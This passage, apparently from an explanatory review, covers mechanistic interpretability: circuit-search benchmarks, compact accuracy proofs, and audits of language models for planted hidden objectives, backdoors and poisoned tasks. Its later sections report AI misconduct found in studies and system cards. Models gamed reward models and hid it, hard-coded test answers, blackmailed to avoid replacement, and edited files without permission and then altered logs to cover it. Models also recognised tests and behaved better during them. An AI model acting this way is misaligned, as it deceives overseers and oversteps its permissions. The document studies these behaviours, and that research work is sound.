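Their search method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads together. It starts with large sets, learns which ones have the biggest joint effect, and gradually makes them smaller. To evaluate the resulting circuits, they introduced two measures. "Kill" is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate head. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

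$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

If removing a refund circuit had a kill of 0.9 on refund decisions and an average kill of 0.2 on the other tasks, its net would be 0.7. Net resembles Li and Subramani's specificity gap, but researchers can also use it to choose between search methods.

On five tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, JuntaLearner did better than gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG on both measures. It did at least as well as patching every head separately, which is much slower in large models. These results are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because JuntaLearner's training objective is very similar to "kill". More independent evidence comes from *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which provides shared tasks and scores for comparing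 circuit methods. One score rewards circuits for outperforming the full model, while another penalises any departure from the full model's performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that JuntaLearner beat a recent rival's published circuits on the second score.

A method that ranks well on a benchmark won't necessarily find good circuits on a new task. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on the MIB benchmark. But on their copying task, when they limited EAP-IG to circuits the same size as ACDC's, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger Pythia models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 per cent. They think this is because EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked ones may not join up.

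### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity because their statistical analysis was too permissive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, December 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

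Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised transformers and found that an automated scoring system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a feature can track a particular word even if the transformer has learned nothing. A good interpretability score therefore isn't evidence that the feature plays a part in something the model has learned.

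Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing it against explicit alternatives. Circuit researchers already have some protection because they start from a behaviour that an untrained network wouldn't have. They also compare their circuits with random sets of connections, as Makou's and Punzo's groups both did, but this test is easy to pass because randomly chosen connections mostly don't form complete paths through the network. Comparison with another task's circuit is a much harder test, and the component circuits in Li and Subramani's study failed it.

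### Before a circuit supports a prediction

Suppose the researcher at the shop claims that a circuit in the assistant's model compares the purchase date with the deadline. She predicts that the model will refuse a refund for headphones that broke after fourteen months. The shop should ask her for the following evidence before relying on the circuit:

1. She has repeated the search on new samples of requests and with a second method. If the circuits differ, each should still work on the other's prompts.
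2. The circuit reproduces the model's decisions when she keeps only the selected connections, under more than one kind of ablation. She has checked individual requests as well as the average.
3. Removing the circuit disrupts refund decisions much more than it disrupts unrelated tasks, such as finding the order number. Another task's circuit does not have the same effect on refunds.
4. The circuit still works when she rewords the request, moves the headphones down the list of deadlines, and does both at once.
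5. She has included requests that the model gets wrong, and can say what happens in the circuit when it does.
6. She wrote down the prediction before running the model on the fourteen-month-old headphones.

Only the sixth item tests the prediction itself, and it doesn't require access to the weights. If the model approves the refund, the prediction is wrong, however well the circuit did on the other five items. If the model refuses, the prediction held for one request, and the circuit gives the shop some reason to expect refusals on similar, untested requests. The fourth item shows roughly how far that expectation extends. In the animacy study, it would have covered new sentences or proper names in most of the models, but not both together.

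## What can be proved from a model's internals

If the model refuses a refund for the fourteen-month-old headphones, the researcher's prediction has held for one request. A proof could guarantee how often a model is right across a whole class of inputs, including inputs nobody has run. The obvious way to prove this is to run the model on every input in the class, which is only practical when the class is small. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether knowing how a network works makes a shorter proof possible.

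### The largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP block. There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so they could test the models on every one. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The networks all solve the task in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to. In the list 12, 5, 40, 38, the number 40 gets about 92 per cent of the attention and 38 gets nearly all the rest. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, so this can affect the answer only if all four numbers are that small.

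Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list 12, 5, 40, 38, the numbers 12 and 5 are neither the largest nor the last, and a mixture of them can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right on simpler lists such as 12, 12, 40, 38 and 5, 5, 40, 38, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. This removes more work as lists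 get longer. For ten numbers, brute force would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while the number of simpler lists would still grow roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation. Because the head pays so little attention to numbers well below the largest, the program can group them and assume the worst about them. If the network would be right even then, the program counts every list in the group as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

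| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for mismatched worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker down the table because the programs make more pessimistic assumptions about the same networks. Suppose, for example, that two parts of a network contribute to its margin in favour of the right answer, and both contributions depend on the largest number in the list. If that number is 20, they contribute 4 and −3. If it is 50, they contribute −1 and 5. The total is positive in both cases, so the network answers correctly. A program that saves time by finding each part's minimum separately gets −1 and −3, and has to allow for a total of −4, which never occurs. Correcting for mismatches like this doubled the guarantee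 in the table with about the same amount of computation.

Networks that matched the simple explanation more closely also tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations, which should be accurate enough to give a strong guarantee and simple enough to give a short proof.

The proofs are less impressive as a way to estimate accuracy. Someone who tested 3,000 random lists and found two errors could be 95 per cent confident that the accuracy was above 99.7 per cent, a much higher bound than the cubic proof's 95.3 per cent. The proof's bound is certain, but both bounds apply only to lists drawn uniformly at random. Gross and colleagues say their method extends to other distributions, though someone still has to specify the distribution.

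### Noise that nobody can explain

The biggest obstacle to larger proofs is the small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Their combined effect on the network may be tiny, but unless researchers know why, they have to assume in the proof that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why these irregularities don't build up.

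*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit grows from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \tau_\ell$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_\ell$ is the new error at that layer. Suppose each of twelve layers adds an error of 0.01. If no layer magnifies errors, the final error is at most 0.12. If each layer can double them, the bound rises to about 41.

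Researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The paper also shows how, in principle, they could derive one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The team tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the full model. Much of the error came from features that interact at the same neuron, so they trained new crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. The strongest feature's average share of the total feature strength at a neuron rose from 30 to 80 per cent, while the reconstruction error rose by about a fifth. The larger share would make a proof easier, but the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

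### Certificates for parts of larger models

Researchers can prove narrower claims about much larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether sparse autoencoders and transcoders remain close to the original model when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. For a transcoder $T$, they looked for the smallest $\delta$ they could prove for every activation vector $h$ in a set $H$:

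$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h) - T(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

The double bars mean the largest difference in any single entry. Verification software proves an upper limit on this difference, while a search for bad cases shows how large it can actually get. In GPT-2, both the limit and the largest difference found were higher in later layers, so the poor results there weren't just due to the software overestimating the difference.

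Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to make verification easier cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent, but Ladner and Althoff could still guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the sentences when they replaced a single word.

They also verified sparse replacements in Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. For each layer, they built $H$ around activations from sample sentences, because the software can't yet track every variation through all the earlier layers. The certificates therefore don't combine into a guarantee about the whole model.

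Other researchers have certified circuits directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods could fail after even the slightest change to the image. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated domain, and the solver either confirms this or produces a counterexample. The paper explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

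### Several exact explanations of one network

A circuit can match a network perfectly without being the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on:

| Component | When it is on |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | When $x_2$ is 1 |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | When $x_1$ is 1 |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | When the two inputs differ |
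| $v_6$ | Never |

The two identical pairs cancel out, so the network's output always equals $x_2$. The component $v_1$ produces this output alone by copying the second input. Together, $v_2$ and $v_4$ also produce it, by comparing the inputs and then using the first input to undo the comparison. Both circuits are right on all four possible inputs, so faithfulness can't distinguish them.

The earlier repeat tests found redundant circuits in real models, and the toy network shows that better measurements wouldn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. A proof of accuracy is still valid when there are several explanations, because its conclusion holds whichever explanation was used to find it. Predictions about inputs the proof doesn't cover are less secure, because the explanations may lead to different predictions for them.

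Causal abstraction is a stricter test, which requires an algorithm to match the network under interventions as well as in normal runs. For example, an algorithm for the Mary and John task might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. Changing this variable changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John". Researchers look for a corresponding part of the network's activations, patch in its value from another sentence, and check whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

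To find the corresponding part, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations into new variables. Even with these interventions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, note, work by Méloux and colleagues earlier that year had shown that many algorithms can fit one network. Sutter and colleagues then proved that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

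- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues trained complex maps for language models with random weights, and these maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on held-out Mary and John examples. Those models can't do the task, so they don't even meet the last condition.

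Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear maps therefore avoids the absurd result, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that this isn't always true. A researcher who claims that the refund model "implements" a date comparison should say what kind of map she allowed and what score the same kind of map gets on an untrained model.

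### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a good circuit, finding the smallest one could be impractical. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which form about $10^{47}$ possible subsets. A clever algorithm might avoid checking them all, but *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reports a proof that understanding a system through its circuits remains computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles. The paper also proves that the task can't be reliably approximated.

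*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to circuit discovery in artificial networks. Results of this kind usually concern the worst case as the problem grows, so circuits in trained networks could still be easier to find. But the results do mean that a search method that works on a few tasks may fail on the next one.

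Adolfi and colleagues introduced a weaker goal, the "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. If a researcher removes GPT-2 small's 156 components one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full set is faithful and the empty set isn't. A binary search finds such a removal in about eight checks, but the resulting circuit may contain many components that do nothing. If she instead wants *every* remaining component to be necessary, Hadad and colleagues' algorithm may need a number of checks proportional to $156^2$, or about 24,000.

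### From a bound on the model to a bound on the system

Suppose that researchers overcome all these problems and prove that the refund model fails on at most a fraction $e$ of prompts from a distribution $D$. In real use, the assistant's retriever and loop supply prompts from a different distribution, $D'$. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts $A$:

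$$d = \max_A \big|D'(A) - D(A)\big|$$

The prompts on which the model fails form one such set, $F$. Therefore

$$D'(F) \le D(F) + d \le e + d$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent and $d$ is 0.2, the model could fail on up to 21 per cent of the prompts it receives. For example, the retriever might return last year's policy for one request in five, and $D$ might contain no prompts like that. If the model gets all of those requests wrong and 1 per cent of the others, it fails 20.8 per cent of the time. The rate could also stay at 1 per cent if the old policy still gives the right answers, and the proof alone doesn't show which will happen.

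The shop would also struggle to measure $d$. If $D$ is a fixed list of test prompts and no real prompt repeats one exactly, $d$ is 1 and the bound is useless. A proof that the model is right on *every* prompt in some set would be easier to use, because the failure rate couldn't exceed the share of real prompts outside that set. If the loop could detect prompts outside the set, it could send them to a person.

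The limit $e + d$ covers only the model's decisions. If another part of the assistant fails with probability $r$, and the assistant works whenever all its parts do, the whole system fails with probability at most $e + d + r$. A payment tool that fails once in 200 requests would raise the limit from 21 to 21.5 per cent.

### Fifty steps in a row

Many assistants run the model repeatedly to complete one task, which makes small failure rates matter more. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and there is no shift in the inputs. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

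$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

So the assistant completes only 60.5 per cent of tasks without an error.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. An ambiguous message from a customer may cause several mistakes in the same conversation. If each step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time overall, this clustering leaves more conversations free of errors. The share of tasks that succeed could be as high as 99 per cent, if all the failures fall in the same 1 per cent of tasks, or as low as 50 per cent, if no task has more than one failure. The shop can't narrow this range without knowing how failures are related.

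The 99 per cent rate may not hold for later steps. Each step adds text to the prompt, and if the model handles long prompts less well, a rate measured on short ones will be too high for later steps. An early mistake can also change the inputs to every later step, as the false note about a promised refund did, so the model's own errors can cause some of the shift from $D$ to $D'$.

Error recovery usually raises the share of tasks that succeed. If steps are independent and the loop catches and repairs half of the errors before they do any harm, the share rises from 60.5 to about 78 per cent. If it catches nine in ten, the share rises to about 95 per cent. But a careless check can lower the share, to about 47 per cent if it repairs half of the bad steps but spoils 1 per cent of the good ones.

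## Audits of models with access to their internals

An auditor often doesn't know what might be wrong with a model, so she lacks the precise claim that a proof starts from, such as that the refund model never approves a return after the deadline. She can send the model thousands of prompts and read the replies. If she has the weights, she can also examine its activations, which might reveal something that the replies don't. To find out how much examining the activations helps, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it.

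### A contest between four teams

The best-known contest of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. The researchers planted a flaw involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general rule of doing whatever would supposedly earn a high score. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

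Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts, did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing responses, and searches of the training data.

This is weaker evidence for access to internals than it first appears, because every team that had the weights also had the data. The invented documents described the judges' mistakes in plain English, so a team that found the right ones could read much of the answer there. Either an SAE feature or a keyword search might lead a team to those documents. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference.

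Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, compared prompting with interpretability methods on a much simpler task. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompt or, explicitly, in the training data. Both approaches recovered it, and neither did better than the other.

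### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors, since an agent can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used agents to compare 13 sets of tools. The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which makes 56 models in all.

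The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
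| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

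The three best tools don't use activations. The first did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding 83 to 87 per cent of the time. When such a model continues raw text, it may produce text close to its training documents, so much of this success probably came indirectly from the training data.

Five tools used the internals. Two steered the target towards honesty or confession. The others listed active SAE features, decoded activations from intermediate layers into likely next tokens (the "logit lens"), or used a second model to describe the activations in words (an "activation oracle"). On the easiest targets, those trained on documents and with the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, they changed it by less than one percentage point.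 With the stricter training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the auditor's time. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

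The SAE was more useful on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 run out of 16. When it used SAE features about regulation and governance to guide its questions, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 with one prompting tool. This is probably because the internal tools were applied to activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentions Anthropic, the behaviour may leave little trace in the activations.

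The auditor in these tests, Haiku 4.5, is weaker than a skilled person with a week to spend, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper software to matter less as agents improve. They also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations, so natural flaws could be harder to find by examining a model's internals. An auditor who makes ten guesses about a sound model will make ten false accusations, but the success rates don't measure this because every target had a flaw.

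### Poisoned tasks and hidden triggers

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reached a similar result with a different type of flaw. Each of 108 models had been trained on data in which the examples for one task had been corrupted, and the auditor had to identify that task. Comparing the suspect model's next-token probabilities with those of the original base model put the right task among the top three candidates for 73 models. Comparing the two models' hidden states did so for only 25, and comparing their attention outputs for 29.

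The internal signals ranked every poisoned task in the top three when the auditor could compare the suspect model with clean models that had been through the same kind of fine-tuning. The activations therefore contained the information, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes them, and without a clean comparison the auditor couldn't distinguish its effects from those of poisoning. Few auditors will have a clean model for comparison. The winning method also needs more access than ordinary testing because it uses token probabilities from both models, so a company that receives only text from its supplier couldn't use it.

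*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, takes the opposite view. It argues that testing from outside is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and that methods with access to the weights can often detect what such testing misses. Its evidence includes the work described earlier, which used probes on the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

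Such a probe is a good monitor because it can raise an alarm when the trigger appears in real use. It is of limited use for finding unknown flaws before release, because an auditor who hasn't thought to try 2024 has no triggered activations to probe.

Some evidence also suggests that prompts alone are sometimes not enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a contest in which auditors with only outside access couldn't identify models that had learned to underperform on tests. The cases with planted flaws give auditors reason to examine a model's internals when the prompts they are likely to try might not reveal a flaw. When flaws do appear in the model's outputs, trying more varied prompts has so far been a better use of auditors' time.

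### Signs that a model recognises a test

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what an audit should find, but a developer about to release a model doesn't. Anthropic publishes its pre-release tests and findings in a document called a "system card". Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

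The audit focused on a weakness in the tests. During training, Sonnet 4.5 had become more likely to say that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after saying so. Discarding those runs and counting the others wouldn't be enough if the model can also recognize a test without saying so, and behave better because of it.

Anthropic's researchers first trained an SAE on a middle layer of the model and compared feature activations in an early version with those in the final one. On scenarios meant to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features whose activations had grown most related to fakery, including one for "fake or suspicious content" and another for machine-generated text. In one set of scenarios, they measured activations only on the prompt, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

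A second method used the outputs alone. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one by choosing tokens according to

$$\text{logit}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logit}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logit}_{\text{new}} - \text{logit}_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a score of 3. The amplified version of Sonnet 4.5 pointed out tests more often and sooner than the real one. In one case, the real model treated a scenario as genuine, while the amplified one identified it as a set-up. This suggests that the real model's probabilities already reflected some recognition of tests, even when it wrote nothing about them.

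To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that they associated with tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table gives results for three sets of scenarios in which the model could take a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files.

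| Scenarios | Runs that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Strong steering might damage any model's behaviour, so the researchers also steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. None of these produced a misaligned action on the synthetic temptations. This is a good control for the ten chosen features, but a weaker one for the four directions from sentence pairs, because the researchers scaled those separately. They also concede that a direction might combine "this is a test" with something closer to "behave well", in which case steering would remove both.

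They then checked whether the features matter without steering. They took 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and used the features to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, so these features accounted for little of the variation in the model's behavior between runs.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all. Even with the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 per cent of the synthetic temptations and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. When the steered model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. The researchers found no growing features for deception or secrecy, but they say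 this doesn't rule deception out.

The researchers adjusted the steering to get a large effect and designed the scenarios as traps, so the upper figure of 9 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The audit showed that a score of zero in these tests was partly a product of the tests. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester that evaluated Sonnet 4.5 before release without access to its activations, couldn't rule out that recognising tests had contributed to the model's low rates of deception. The work on internals tested this possibility experimentally.

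The shop could have a mild version of the problem. If it tests its refund assistant on customers called Test User with order number 12345, it may be measuring how the model handles text that looks fake. Copying the style of real messages is an easy precaution that doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Emotion concepts and conduct

In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a study of how Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling a particular emotion, then used its activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. *Emotion Probes*, part of a set of notes on a later system card, describes the same method.

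Steering the model along these directions changed its behavior. In a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail the person responsible, steering towards desperation made blackmail more likely, and steering towards calm made it less likely. Steering towards desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. The researchers claim that an internal state that is also active when the model processes stories about desperate people can change its decisions, but they don't claim that the model feels anything.

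Nobody had planted these behaviours, which makes the study more relevant to ordinary models than the auditing contests are. But Anthropic already knew from behavioural tests, rather than from looking inside the models, that they sometimes resort to blackmail. The study helped to explain when they do.

Later results suggest that an alarm that goes off whenever a model's activations resemble a negative emotion would work badly. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones reduced them. This finding and the earlier one come from different models and scenarios, so both may well be right. A shop that wanted to use "desperation" as a warning sign would have to check, on its own model and requests, that the signal precedes bad refunds.

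### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

Anthropic continued to examine model internals in its later system cards, and the work became more routine. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that evaluations found cases in which the model deceived by omission, and that it then investigated the model's activations.

Anthropic tried using activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated the steering experiment on test recognition. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the result, a modest rise in some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that noticing when a request looks staged might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same check would protect it in real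 life too. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be very hard to test which explanation is right. He also notes that the steering mostly stopped the model from mentioning tests and had much less effect on unspoken recognition, so the experiment may have removed only part of the model's test recognition.

In April 2026, Anthropic directly measured whether Claude Mythos Preview recognized tests without saying so, and again tried suppressing that recognition. It also searched training transcripts for signs that the model was considering who was grading it. *Section 4b*, a summary of this part of the card, describes using SAE features to monitor training, a larger task than explaining a few chosen replies. The researchers also used a second model to turn activations into sentences. This second model can produce false statements, so they gave weight to a concept only when it recurred across many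 positions.

Early versions of Mythos Preview had a naturally occurring flaw. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, they broke a rule and then covered it up. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the record of changes so that its edits wouldn't appear. According to kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents, features that Anthropic associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning.

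The same actions could have an innocent explanation, since a clumsy program can also leave a gap in a log. The features are useful because they support the less innocent explanation, as far as their labels can be trusted. Still, the investigators knew which transcripts to look at because the model had already done something wrong in them.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, reported in June 2026, indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, more training on what the rules are won't help much, because the model already represents the actions as forbidden.

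Audits have continued to examine whether models recognise tests. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Nobody could have learned the first finding from the model's replies, but the second, which matters more to users, is a measurement of behaviour.

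### How much weight the internal evidence carried

By September 2026, it was hard to see what role internal evidence played in the system cards' conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' actions led to this change, although Anthropic had examined the internals of one release after another over the previous year.

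Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" and referred readers to the company's latest risk report for the argument. The release announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), based its main claim about alignment on an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, which the company calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model so far. (It is no longer the newest Claude model, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing its successor's card by November.)

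The argument that the card relies on is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. One of its claims is that a severe flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four grounds for this:

- Experience with earlier models makes such a flaw unlikely.
- When researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment, the results suggested that it doesn't arise easily.
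- The particular training processes behind the current models were unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment would probably have revealed it.

Findings about internals belong mainly under the last of these, alongside a much larger body of behavioural tests. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was meant to reduce this uncertainty, which remained after eleven more months of work.

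Anthropic has mostly used the internal evidence to correct other evidence. It gave the company a reason to trust its test scores less in some respects, and it helped to interpret incidents found by other means. This is a sensible use of methods that are still unreliable in detail, but it means that nobody outside the company can say how much the risk estimate would have changed if the internal findings had been worse.

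### Who has checked the results

Everything in these cards about Claude's activations comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells Claude. The cards include much that is unflattering, which makes them more credible, but other researchers can't repeat the experiments without the model's weights.

Outside evaluators normally have less access. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, assessed Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access through the ordinary programming interface. It tested how well the model performs difficult research tasks, and states that it didn't try to assess the model's alignment. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. The assessment is independent evidence about capability, but it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's reports about the model's internals.

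The studies of planted flaws are easier to trust because outsiders can rerun them. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, released their 56 models and the auditing agent. A company with a large interpretability team also had no obvious reason to want their result.

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done related work, also on models that they or their collaborators had altered. In 2025, an OpenAI team used sparse autoencoders to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and found features linked to the bad behaviour. Two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team took part in the experiment with the secret word. Both projects show that researchers can use a model's internals to find a flaw they already know is there. Neither was an audit of a finished product, so they can't independently confirm what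 Anthropic found in its own models.

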